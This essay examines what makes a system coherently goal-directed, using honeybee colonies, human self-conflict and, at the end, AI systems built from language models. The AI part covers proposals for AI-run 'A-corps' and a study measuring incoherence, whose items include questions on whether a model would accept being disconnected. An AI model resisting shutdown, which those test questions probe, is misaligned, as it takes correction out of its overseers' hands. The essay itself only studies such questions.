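Visscher also estimated that perhaps one worker in 10,000 lays these eggs. In a colony of 35,000, that would be three or four bees.

### Relatedness or efficiency?

The derivation predicts that policing, the removal of workers' eggs, is most common where queens have many mates. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers compared 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers policed one another in all 7 of the species studied in which they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of 34 other species. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 percent of males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 percent in species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

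This is strong evidence that relatedness matters, but the 7 species that police without being more related to the queen's sons need another explanation. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) argues that workers police to make the colony more efficient, not purely because of relatedness. Two ant species also fit the simple rule badly. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that *Camponotus floridanus* workers police eggs in large colonies but not in young, small ones, although relatedness is the same in both. In *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)*, workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males in a colony whose queen had an effective 3.5 mates. Those workers may have escaped policing because their nests have many rooms with only a few workers in each.

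The two explanations affect the coherence test differently. If policing evolved only because it saves labour, a single-agent model is enough, because we can describe policing as something the colony does to reproduce more. But if the colony's goal is simply to rear as many new queens and males as possible, it makes no difference whose sons the males are, so the single-agent model gives no reason for policing to vary with the queen's number of mates. A divided model, in which workers have different interests, predicts this variation. It also predicts that some workers will lay eggs and others will eat them, which would be strange behaviour for a single agent. The single-agent model still works well for foraging, where the workers' interests hardly differ.

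### Does enforced coherence count?

Honeybee workers also control which females become queens, by raising a few larvae in extra-large cells on special food. Strassmann and Queller describe *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees whose workers lack this control. All female larvae grow in cells of the same size with the same amount of food, and 5 to 20 percent develop into queens. The colony needs a new queen only occasionally, so workers kill the surplus.

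The honeybee colony's coherence is therefore partly enforced, much as a fly's depends on genes that silence selfish ones. We can call a goal shared if the parts would serve it even when free to do otherwise, and enforced if they serve it only because something prevents them from doing otherwise. One might object that a group held together by force has no common goal, just as prisoners and their guards have none.

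The proximate reading of coherence considers only what the parts do now, so a colony that relies on enforcement can still be coherent. An egg removed within the hour has almost no effect on the colony, and the workers that remove it are also parts of the colony. If a beekeeper had to remove the eggs by hand, only the colony and beekeeper together would be coherent.

On the evolutionary account, workers seem to have evolved much of the restraint that was once enforced on them. Visscher dissected 3,176 workers and found that 96.5 percent had completely undeveloped ovaries, so other bees don't have to stop these workers from laying. Ratnieks describes a comparison of the honeybee with nine wasp species, in which fewer workers laid eggs where policing removed more of the eggs. This is probably because natural selection doesn't favour workers that spend effort on eggs that others will eat. The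 University of Sussex describes worker insects as "to some degree oppressed", but adds that they aren't working as slaves, because they also pass on their genes by rearing brothers and sisters. Workers therefore gain from the colony's success in a way that prisoners don't usually gain from a prison's.

Coherence that depends on enforcement can fail when the enforcement fails. If a colony loses its queen, some workers develop their ovaries and lay eggs. Strassmann and Queller report a study of several bee and wasp species in which up to 40 percent of workers in queenless colonies did so. But this isn't clear evidence of a hidden conflict, because a colony that can't raise a new queen can reproduce only through its workers' sons, so laying eggs also serves the colony. An experimenter could learn more by keeping the queen and preventing the workers from removing eggs. If laying stayed rare,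 the workers' restraint would no longer depend on day-to-day policing, though it might still disappear over many generations.

### Two standards for a colony

Queller and Strassmann think that enforced cooperation can be enough to make an organism. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, they define an organism as a unit whose subunits have all evolved to be highly cooperative, with very little conflict. They treat cooperation and conflict as two dimensions, because a group can be high or low in both. Trees growing in the same field may have little conflict, but they don't cooperate. *Polistes* wasps rear young together, but they also fight over who reproduces, sometimes to the death. An established honeybee colony has a lot of cooperation and little conflict, so it qualifies as an organism. They develop this account in *Beyond society* (2009), which argues that an organism's parts needn't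 touch, be genetically identical or even belong to the same species.

The two dimensions match the two halves of the criterion's second condition, that parts contribute to the endpoint and don't work against it. A colony's position on these dimensions can change. When a colony divides, the old queen leaves with much of the workforce, and the first new queen to emerge stings her rivals to death in their cells. *Contextual organismality* describes this as a shift from intense conflict among potential queens to very high cooperation once one queen is established. A tester who includes the days of fighting in the range will therefore find more conflict than one who starts a week later.

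Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen set a stricter condition in 2009. They showed that one can treat a group as an agent that maximises its own fitness if there is no selection within the group, as when the members are genetically identical. If members can still gain at one another's expense, selection may favour traits that harm the group. Their model treated all members as interchangeable, so it didn't cover honeybee colonies, in which the queen reproduces and the workers do the other jobs.

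Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend it to colonies in which only the queen reproduces. They give each colony *i* an expected reproductive success *wᵢ* and a genetic score *pᵢ*, which can stand for how many copies of some gene its queen carries. The change in the average score due to selection is

Δ*p* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*)

The right-hand side is the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together across colonies. A gene spreads only if queens that carry it head more successful colonies. Workers never reproduce in this model, so a gene can't spread by helping one worker at the colony's expense. Selection changes nothing if all colonies do equally well, but if a better design is possible, a rare gene that produces it will spread. Twyman and Gardner use six results of this kind to connect selection to maximisation.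 All six hold if the queen's genes determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes also affect what it does, one of the results is guaranteed to be informative only when workers are related to the queen.

Real honeybees depart slightly from the model. One male in a thousand is a worker's son, and young queens from the same colony kill each other, so there is some selection within colonies. The model also leaves out differences between the sexes. A honeybee colony therefore falls slightly short of Gardner and Grafen's condition but easily meets Queller and Strassmann's. The results differ partly because the conditions have different purposes. Gardner and Grafen want to prove that selection will design groups as if they were maximising fitness, and a few successful cheats are enough to invalidate the proof. A tester who wants to predict a colony's behaviour can tolerate a few cheats if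 the predictions stay nearly right.

### Is the hive the agent and the bee the organism?

Some philosophers hold that the more fully something belongs to a larger organism, the less it is an organism itself. If a honeybee colony is an organism, a honeybee would then be less of an organism than a blue-banded bee, which has a similar anatomy but is solitary. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart from Concepts of the Organism*, avoids this difficulty by distinguishing organisms from agents.

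Mann defines an organism by its metabolism. Its parts belong to a single network of chemical reactions, organised around a few highly connected ones, which turns energy from outside into energy the whole can use. A honeybee has such a network, but a hive doesn't. Mann defines an agent as a system whose parts' sensing and control ultimately serve the survival, and possibly the reproduction, of the whole. A solitary bee works for her own survival and reproduction, whereas a honeybee worker works mainly for the hive's. So the bee is the organism and the hive is the main agent, although each bee still has some goals of her own. Mann also gives the example of honeypot ants, whose workers each have their own metabolism but spend their whole lives serving the colony. Up to half of them hang from the roof of the nest all their lives, with their abdomens full of food for the others.

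Mann is probably right that the two concepts can pick out different things, since a boundary drawn around a metabolism may not enclose everything that serves one goal. It is less clear that there must be one main agent. Mann argues that the hive's goals matter more to a worker than her own survival, which fits a bee that dies stinging an intruder. But a worker that lays eggs and a young queen that kills her rivals seem to have goals that the hive doesn't share, and Mann admits that drones complicate the account.

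The sting can also be explained in two ways. The worker may be acting for the colony, or she may be promoting her own inclusive fitness by protecting her relatives. As with Gardner's white blood cell, the two explanations make different predictions only when the interests of the part and the whole differ. In a hive, those interests differ most clearly over the production of males, where the colony looks least like a single agent.

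### Bees and colonies as agents

A forager and her colony can both meet the criterion, because they are tested on different endpoints over different ranges of conditions. The forager's endpoint might be to bring nectar home, over ordinary flights with different winds and flowers. She can probably reach it by many routes, and her eyes, wings and memory all contribute. The colony's endpoint might be a supply of nectar that matches its needs, over a whole summer. We can't use the colony's goal to predict which way a forager will fly around a tree, or the forager's goal to predict how many other bees will forage tomorrow.

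This creates a difficulty for the third condition. A description that gives each of 35,000 bees her own goal is technically a divided model, and it could predict more than any description of the colony as a whole. Whether the extra goals are worth including depends on what the tester wants to predict. Thousands of separate goals add much complexity and very little accuracy to a prediction of the colony's total nectar intake. Predictions about the fate of male eggs, however, improve greatly when the model assigns different interests to the queen, the laying workers and the workers that remove the eggs. Anyone testing a system made of agents, including a collection of AI instances, therefore has to say in advance which level the predictions are about.

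The levels also interact. A forager may dance less today than yesterday, although the flowers are just as good and her flight just as short. We can't predict this change from her own goal of bringing nectar home, but we can if we know that the colony has more nectar coming in than it can process.

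## People whose goals conflict

People are the standard example of something that pursues goals. Yet a person who sets an alarm for six, turns it off and sleeps until nine seems to work against himself, much as a honeybee worker that lays her own eggs works against her colony.

Okasha points out that people fit Nagel's behavioural marks badly. Some don't persist with a goal, but pursue it briefly and then do something else. When one way of reaching a goal fails, they may try another, but they may also change the goal or give up. Okasha concludes that theorists count human action as goal-directed because it comes from a conscious representation of a goal, not because it resembles the control of body temperature. The ethologist David McFarland thought that even people's goals are a delusion that natural selection has built into them. According to Okasha, McFarland seems to have thought this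 because he didn't believe in mental representations. Anyone who believes that people have goals still has to explain how people can so often act against them.

### Two ways to lack unity

As Okasha's comparisons with the fly and the mouse suggested, a person can lack unity because their goals conflict or because their actions don't serve those goals. Suppose a nurse wants to finish a degree this year and also takes every extra shift to save for a house. She doesn't have enough hours for both. A second nurse wants only the degree and keeps her evenings free for it, but spends them tidying her notes instead of studying. We could tell the two cases apart by giving each nurse ten more free hours a week, which would help the first much more than the second.

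Small lapses of both kinds are common, but Okasha thinks we can still speak of what someone wants unless the lapses are very many or very serious.

### Why a person has to be one agent

Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, gives a practical reason for a person to be unified. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard replies that even if he is right, people have to act, and each has only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and sent contradictory orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done, so they would have to settle the disagreement somehow. Deliberation requires a further kind of unity. Someone deciding what to do looks for reasons to act on one desire or another, rather than just waiting to see which wins, and regards those reasons as their own.

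This explains unity at a single moment. Korsgaard accepts that one body could contain a series of agents, each unified only while it lasted. But careers, friendships and even healthy habits make sense only if the person who starts them will be there to continue them. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes. She compares a person to a state. People with a shared history and territory are a nation, but they form a state only when they adopt a way of settling conflicts and making decisions together.

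Kennett and Matthews (2003), in *The Unity and disunity of agency*, also argue that agents need unity at any given moment and over time. They add that social roles, such as parent or teacher, require people to see themselves as having the role for years and being subject to its demands. In their view, a life without any such role lacks something valuable. Dissociation, in which parts of someone's memory or identity become disconnected, can make such roles impossible, so Kennett and Matthews think treatment should aim to restore unified agency.

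In *The Bounds of Agency*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (1997) starts from overall rational unity rather than from the body or a whole life, and argues that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to achieve that unity within one point of view. Several human beings could therefore form a single "group person", and one human being could contain several persons. In *Why do individuals matter?*, Rovane (2006) gives Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde as a fictional example, and says that people with some dissociative disorders may show several centres of this kind of unity. In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) adds that rational unity is always the product of effort and will.

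These accounts suggest different boundaries for the system. Korsgaard's gives a reason to draw the boundary around the body, since with present technology the body is what acts. On Rovane's, we would have to find out which beliefs and aims someone is trying to make consistent with one another. Both accounts are about what an agent needs or is committed to, whereas the coherence test measures how well the parts actually work together. Someone can be fully committed to unity and still fail to achieve it every evening. The commitment still affects behaviour, because a person who notices a conflict among their goals may treat it as a problem and try to solve it, which an ant with a fluke gives no sign of doing.

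### Making and breaking the same promise

Suppose Tom resolves every morning to be in bed by 11 p.m., but every night at 11 he starts another TV episode. He already knows each morning how much he will enjoy the episode and how tired he will be, so he isn't learning anything new during the day.

One explanation is that Tom discounts the future hyperbolically. The psychiatrist George Ainslie and others have used this idea to explain why people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. On the simplest version, a reward of size *A* that is *D* hours away has a present value of

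*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures how strongly the person discounts delay. Say that the episode is worth 50 to Tom at 11 p.m., that feeling rested is worth 100 at 7 the next morning, and that *k* is 0.25.

| Time (invented figures) | Value of the episode | Value of feeling rested | Tom prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | 10.0 | 14.3 | Bed |
| 3 p.m. | 16.7 | 20.0 | Bed |
| 7 p.m. | 25.0 | 25.0 | Neither |
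| 11 p.m. | 50.0 | 33.3 | The episode |

Tom's preference reverses at 7 p.m., although the two rewards haven't changed. This wouldn't happen if he discounted exponentially, with each hour of delay reducing a reward's value by the same percentage. At 5 percent an hour, a rested morning is worth about 66 at 11 p.m., so he would prefer to go to bed whenever we asked him. At 10 percent it is worth about 43, so he would always prefer the episode and would have no reason to make the promise.

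A model of Tom as a single agent with the goal of being rested predicts what he does in the morning but is wrong every night. A model that divides him into a daytime Tom and a night-time Tom does better, but so does the formula, which predicts when he will switch without assuming a second goal. So far, Tom's case is like that of the infected ant, where a rule about temperature predicted the biting as well as the fluke's goal did.

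But Tom, unlike the ant, also asks his sister at noon to change the password to his streaming account until morning, and at 11:15 p.m. he phones her and begs for it. The formula doesn't predict this unless we add that Tom expects to change his mind and treats that as an obstacle. We are then describing him as someone who plans against his later self and then tries to defeat the plan, which makes the second goal worth including.

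If the endpoint is a rested Tom and the range includes the evenings, he fails the test because part of him regularly works against that endpoint. A broader endpoint that includes both rest and entertainment wouldn't explain why he arranges to lose his password and then tries to get it back.

Tom's preference may not have reversed, though. He may still want to go to bed at 11 but be too tired to get off the sofa. A flatmate could find out by offering to switch off the television. If Tom's preference has reversed, he will refuse, but if he is only too tired to move, he may be grateful.

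### Split brains

Korsgaard's example of two disagreeing halves of a brain is based on real patients. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Whatever appears to the left of where someone is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, but speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In the classic experiments, a patient shown a word on the left would say they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the object the word named.

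Korsgaard thinks such cases suggest that the hemispheres have no deeper connection than two married people, who share a home and may communicate. She notes that the patients seem normal in everyday life and that only experiments reveal the separation, partly because the hemispheres have other ways to communicate. For example, if the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right feels the tug and looks too. For Korsgaard, unity consists in this coordination and doesn't require a single subject that has all the experiences.

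In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests of two patients that didn't fit the classic account. The patients could report whether and where something had appeared across their whole field of view, in speech or with either hand. But they couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. The researchers concluded that the patients had divided perception but undivided consciousness. Critics, including Michael Gazzaniga, who had run many of the classic experiments, replied that one hemisphere may have been cueing the other, much as in Korsgaard's example of the neck. Each hemisphere also has some control over both sides of the body. With only two patients, it is hard to know how typical the results are.

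We can apply the coherence test without settling the dispute about consciousness. When a patient can't tell whether two shapes match because each hemisphere lacks the other's information, neither hemisphere is trying to give the wrong answer. Similarly, a honeybee colony can be coherent even though each forager knows about only a few flowers. Separate processing therefore isn't enough to show that a person has conflicting goals.

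Better evidence of conflict comes from a few patients whose hands worked against each other, usually soon after surgery. For example, one hand undid the buttons that the other had just fastened. If the endpoint is getting dressed, such a patient fails the coherence test while the conflict lasts. The conflict usually passes, which fits Korsgaard's view that parts sharing a body are under pressure to cooperate.

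### Paying to go in circles

Tom's preferences change over time. A person's preferences can also be inconsistent at a single moment, even if every part of the person is working toward the same end.

Suppose Anna is choosing a holiday and prefers the mountains to the sea, the sea to the city, and the city to the mountains. She has booked the city, but she pays her travel agent 10 euros to change to the sea, which she prefers. She pays another 10 euros to change to the mountains, and 10 more to change back to the city. She now has the holiday she started with and 30 euros less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the travel agent could repeat it until Anna noticed or ran out of money.

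Anna could have reached these preferences sensibly. She cares equally about quiet, weather and food, and picks whichever holiday is better on at least two of them.

| What Anna cares about | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Mountains | Sea | City |
| Weather | Sea | City | Mountains |
| Food | City | Mountains | Sea |

The mountains beat the sea on quiet and food, the sea beats the city on quiet and weather, and the city beats the mountains on weather and food. Anna's three concerns all serve her goal of a good holiday, but the way she combines them makes her prefer the mountains to the sea, the sea to the city, and the city to the mountains. Her preferences are inconsistent, even though she doesn't have the kind of internal conflict that keeps Tom awake.

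Grace gives an example of the reverse. Two couples are sitting in cars parked in their driveways. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. While both cars stay parked, a consistent preference for staying parked fits the behaviour of each equally well, but only the second contains two parts with opposed goals. Grace expects the difference to show eventually, because the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

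### Does consistency require a goal?

The money pump argument seems to show that anything that doesn't want to waste its resources should have consistent preferences. Some writers on AI argue that advanced systems will therefore tend to pursue goals. Rohin Shah objects that consistency alone doesn't imply anything about behaviour.

Grace restates his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. She assigns a utility of 1 to every possible history of the world in which the creature always makes the twitch it would in fact make given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other history. The creature then maximises its expected utility perfectly, and we could construct a similar function for anything else. Learning that something maximises expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call pursuing a goal.

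The same defense applies to Anna. She may have wanted to book the city, the sea, the mountains and the city again, in that order. Grace points out that an airline hasn't cheated people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Shah is right that such a function always exists. It wouldn't help the creature pass the coherence test, because it only lists the twitches. But this supports his point, since it means the goal has to come from something other than consistency.

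Grace replies that even if consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour, it may make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that whether a creature is consistent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the program really wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting $1 a week by its own standards, even though an observer could say it wanted exactly this series of deals. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to do so.

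Grace expects such changes to make a creature more effective at roughly what it wanted before. If it values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue balls, depending on the occasion, it will more likely settle on about twelve than start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also argues that inconsistency wastes effort. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other won't get far in either direction, and a company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its time undoing its own work.

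These last examples are persuasive, but because they involve parts that oppose each other, they show the benefits of internal coherence more clearly than those of preference consistency. Anna would save a few booking fees if she ranked her holidays consistently, but she wouldn't become much more devoted to any goal. Tom has more to gain. He would sleep better if he kept to his daytime preference, and if he gave up the resolution, he could at least enjoy his series without phoning his sister.

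Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, and they still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She also suggests that some inconsistency may be useful, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

### A committee inside one person

Preferences can also have gaps without being circular. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes someone who prefers a pepperoni or mushroom pizza to a plain cheese one, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. This person won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni one. An indifferent person would be willing to swap, so this isn't indifference. No ordinary utility function over pizzas fits these choices, since it would have to rank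 pepperoni above mushroom, below it or level with it.

A committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and either can veto a swap that makes the pizza worse by their own standard. We can score each pizza for the two members in that order, so plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both toppings together are (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap from cheese to pepperoni, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. It rejects a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, because the first member would lose a point. The committee can't end up paying for a series of swaps that returns it to the pizza it started with, because the members would veto any step that left one of them worse off.

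Wentworth argues that a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, can represent any preferences that don't go in circles, as long as it has enough members and we treat different histories as different states where the past affects a choice. He gives the example of someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Since people's choices often depend on the past, he suggests that such a committee may describe a person better than a single utility function does.

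This is a promising way to describe someone who hesitates between two jobs and stays in the one they have. It fits Tom less well, because no part of him has a reliable veto. A commenter on the essay similarly suggested that weakness of will looks more like a tug of war between groups of subagents. If the committee decided by majority instead of unanimity, it could also go in circles, as Anna's three concerns do.

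Another difficulty resembles Shah's. A committee can represent any preferences that don't form a circle, so the fact that one represents yours is no evidence that your brain contains its members. Okasha distinguishes what a person does from what parts of their brain do. For example, the visual cortex processes information, but the person sees a car coming and gets out of the way. To justify saying that part of a person has its own wants, we would need that assumption to predict something new, as assuming a night-time Tom predicts the phone call. Wentworth would bet that a complete brain scan would reveal something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one, but nobody can make such a scan yet.

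The couple in the parked car behave like Wentworth's committee. Each can veto the other's trip, so they stay in the driveway, and nobody can exploit them. But both would do better if they agreed to climb the mountain this weekend and swim in the sea the next. Wentworth and David Lorell argued similarly in a 2023 sequel that subagents have an incentive to make deals that fill the gaps in their shared preferences. If they are right, Grace's pressure toward consistency applies to gaps in preferences as well as circular preferences, at least when the members can trust each other to keep a bargain.

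### Someone with many projects

Maria plays the cello, coaches a football team, restores old motorcycles and is learning Finnish. Nothing she does for the cello helps with her Finnish. If we look for one endpoint that everything in her life contributes to, we find either nothing or something like "a full life", which would fit almost any set of hobbies and predicts very little.

But Maria's projects don't work against each other, apart from competing for time. If we test for each goal separately, she may pass all four tests. When a concert is coming up, she uses her hands, her memory and her diary to prepare for it, and she will find another room if her usual one is locked. A model with four goals predicts her week better than a model with one, but it also needs a rule for how she divides her time, such as putting the closest deadline first. This rule resembles what Korsgaard means by a way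 of choosing, and it makes Maria a single agent even though she has several goals.

The criterion is therefore too strict as a test of whether someone is an agent at all. It was designed to test whether a system pursues a particular endpoint, and for that purpose Maria's other interests matter only if they regularly undermine the one we are testing. Okasha's requirement for people is also weaker than it first appears, because their goals need not reinforce each other as long as they aren't clearly inconsistent. Maria's goals easily meet that condition.

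In *Segmented Agency*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram (2013) questions whether people should aim for unity over a whole life. He criticises the common view that a well-functioning agent has one consistent set of long-term policies about what counts as a reason. He thinks people survive by specialising in one social role after another, each with its own standards, and that the world is too surprising for any set of policies to cover every change. His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s, whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. To save his life, the professor has to abandon all of these policies, and none of them gives him a reason to. If a decision is fully his own only when it follows from his policies, then his decision to flee isn't fully his own, but Millgram thinks this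 is exactly when the professor is thinking for himself.

The example is good evidence against treating fixed policies as the source of a person's unity, but weaker evidence against a lasting goal, since the professor presumably wanted to stay alive both before and after he gave up his policies. Millgram's other example, of someone who decides that philosophy is not for them and leaves the profession, is harder to explain with a single goal. We might describe this person's career accurately with one goal for the first ten years and a different one for the next twenty. A tester would then find a clear goal in either period, but no single goal across all thirty years.

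Tom also has different goals at different times, but he is not segmented in Millgram's sense. A philosopher who becomes a journalist doesn't usually alternate each day between trying to return to philosophy and trying to stay away. One change of goals in thirty years adds little complexity to a model of the person, and the journalist doesn't have to undo the work they did as a philosopher. Tom switches between conflicting goals every day, and while pursuing each one he spends some of his time working against the other.

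## AI systems built from language models

Korsgaard argues that people need to be unified because each of them has only one body to act with. This reason doesn't apply to AI systems, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same system at once, give them unrelated tasks, and delete any of them a minute later.

Most of these systems now rest on a language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Learning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers, and connect it to tools such as a web browser. If someone asks such a system to fix a bug, it can read the code, change it, run the tests, and try something else if they fail, which shows a good deal of plasticity and persistence. The description "it is trying to get the tests to pass"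 is much shorter than a list of the weights, and it predicts much of what the system will do. The single-agent model therefore often works well for a single bug, but it is harder to apply to long tasks, repeated attempts and groups of copies.

### Weights, runs and teams

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine that in 2030 someone lets the AI system Claude speed up their home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out small, cheap models to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell the person that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes could be one actor, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

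The weights of a language model do nothing until someone runs them, and the instructions supply much of the goal. The same weights may produce arguments for a tax in one conversation and against it in another. Testing the weights as one system across all conversations would be like testing all the thermostats from one factory as a single system, although their owners have set them to different temperatures. Drawing the system's boundary around the weights works better for testing tendencies that appear under any instructions, such as flattering the user.

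For most tasks, a single run is a more natural choice of system to test. The run includes everything the model writes and everything its tools return, from the first instruction until the model stops. Its parts are the tools and the successive steps, and a later step can undo an earlier one.

The system can also be a team of instances (running copies of a model) that pass work to each other. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 subagents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. A tester has to say in advance whether the predictions are about the individual instances or the team, as with the bee and the hive.

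Arbel and colleagues care about the boundary because a penalty can't deter one AI system if it falls on another. They propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The systems in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals, so they would share control only with systems that had the same goals. Badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect that, in the long run, each surviving A-corp will pursue a coherent set of goals, even if some of its lower-level AI "employees" don't share them.

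This coherence would be enforced, as in a hive where workers eat eggs laid by other workers. But ordinary companies face the same pressures, and their employees still sometimes put their own careers ahead of the company. A-corps might be more unified because they could run copies of one model, but competition alone is unlikely to guarantee unity.

### Shea on unity of purpose

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that most accounts of AI agency are incomplete because they address whether a system can pursue and achieve goals, but not whether its goals fit together.

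Accounts based on behaviour, such as Dennett's, implicitly require coherence, because we can attribute goals to a system from its behaviour only if that behaviour forms a fairly coherent pattern. On other accounts, a system has goals if it contains real representations of them and performs calculations that use them. A system could meet this condition by representing twenty goals and calculating expertly how to achieve each one, even if its actions for one goal kept ruining the others. Shea argues that such accounts should also require coherence.

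His example is a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. It makes little sense to give up some respect to get food and then, a moment later, give up food to gain respect. An AI system that books travel could make the same mistake. Suppose it pays 80 euros extra for a flight that saves an hour, and then saves 20 euros by choosing a train that takes two hours longer. The user spends 60 euros more and arrives an hour later than if the system had made neither choice. Each choice might look reasonable if one part of the system handled only flights and another only trains.

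In *Representation and Agency*, a summary from April 2026, Shea describes mechanisms that keep the trade-offs between goals relatively stable, so that one action doesn't undermine what another was meant to achieve. He describes them by this effect and says engineers could provide them through a system's architecture or its training. For example, developers of a travel-booking system could make the parts that book flights and trains use the same price for an hour of the user's time. Or they could reward the system for the whole trip instead of for each booking.

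Shea treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how sophisticated a system's mechanisms are for keeping it from undermining itself. A system with more complicated ways of choosing actions has more opportunities to undermine itself, so it needs these mechanisms more. He seems right that people often overlook this. Chai and Railton's list of seven capacities that make up agency includes planning, learning and autonomy, but not unity among a system's goals. However, having such mechanisms isn't the same as being coherent. A thermostat doesn't need them because it has only one setting, while people have many ways to balance their goals but still act against them, for example by staying up too late.

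In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed coherence among six traits of goal-directed agents. He considered a system coherent if it is unified behind the one plan it judges best. The other five traits were awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, caring about large-scale effects, and flexibility. All six come in degrees, so an AI system could plan very well and still have little coherence. Ngo thought coherence was easiest to understand in groups. AI instances that had learned to cooperate during training would probably form a more coherent group than instances that had learned to compete.

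Ngo also distinguished between the objective that training selects for and the system's own goals. Training keeps changes to the weights that improve the model's score, which gives the model something like an evolutionary history. So the evolutionary reading of coherence may apply to language models, though it can't apply to thermostats. But just as a jay needn't want offspring, a model trained to score well needn't have a high score as its goal.

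### A survey about hot messes

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, which he called the hot mess theory. He reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

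He tested the idea with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also describes. Four people listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each saw the list in a random order. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

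The ratings came from only eleven people, and they are evidence of how people think about coherence more than of how anything behaves. The question also combined how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company might score badly on the first because it makes a thousand products, even if its departments cooperate perfectly.

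### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, wanted to measure AI systems directly. They had a model attempt the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much individual results differ from the average. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, if the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, if its mistakes cancel out on average.

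For software tasks, they scored each unit test (an automatic check of one piece of the program) as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The table applies this scoring to four invented agents that attempt the same task many times, with four tests per attempt.

| Agent (invented figures) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes three tests and fails the fourth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
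| Passes each test 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 25% |
| Passes each test 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Passes each test 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The first and third agents fail equally often, but only the first always fails in the same way. The last three rows show that an agent that almost never fails can be more "incoherent" than one that usually does. If an agent passes every test with the same probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is *p*.

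For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the same division based on the probabilities a model gives to the answers. Two other versions led to similar conclusions.

### What the models did

Hägele and colleagues published their results in January 2026, but the main models they tested came out in the first half of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

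The tasks included difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, 5,700 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The models usually attempted each question or problem 30 times.

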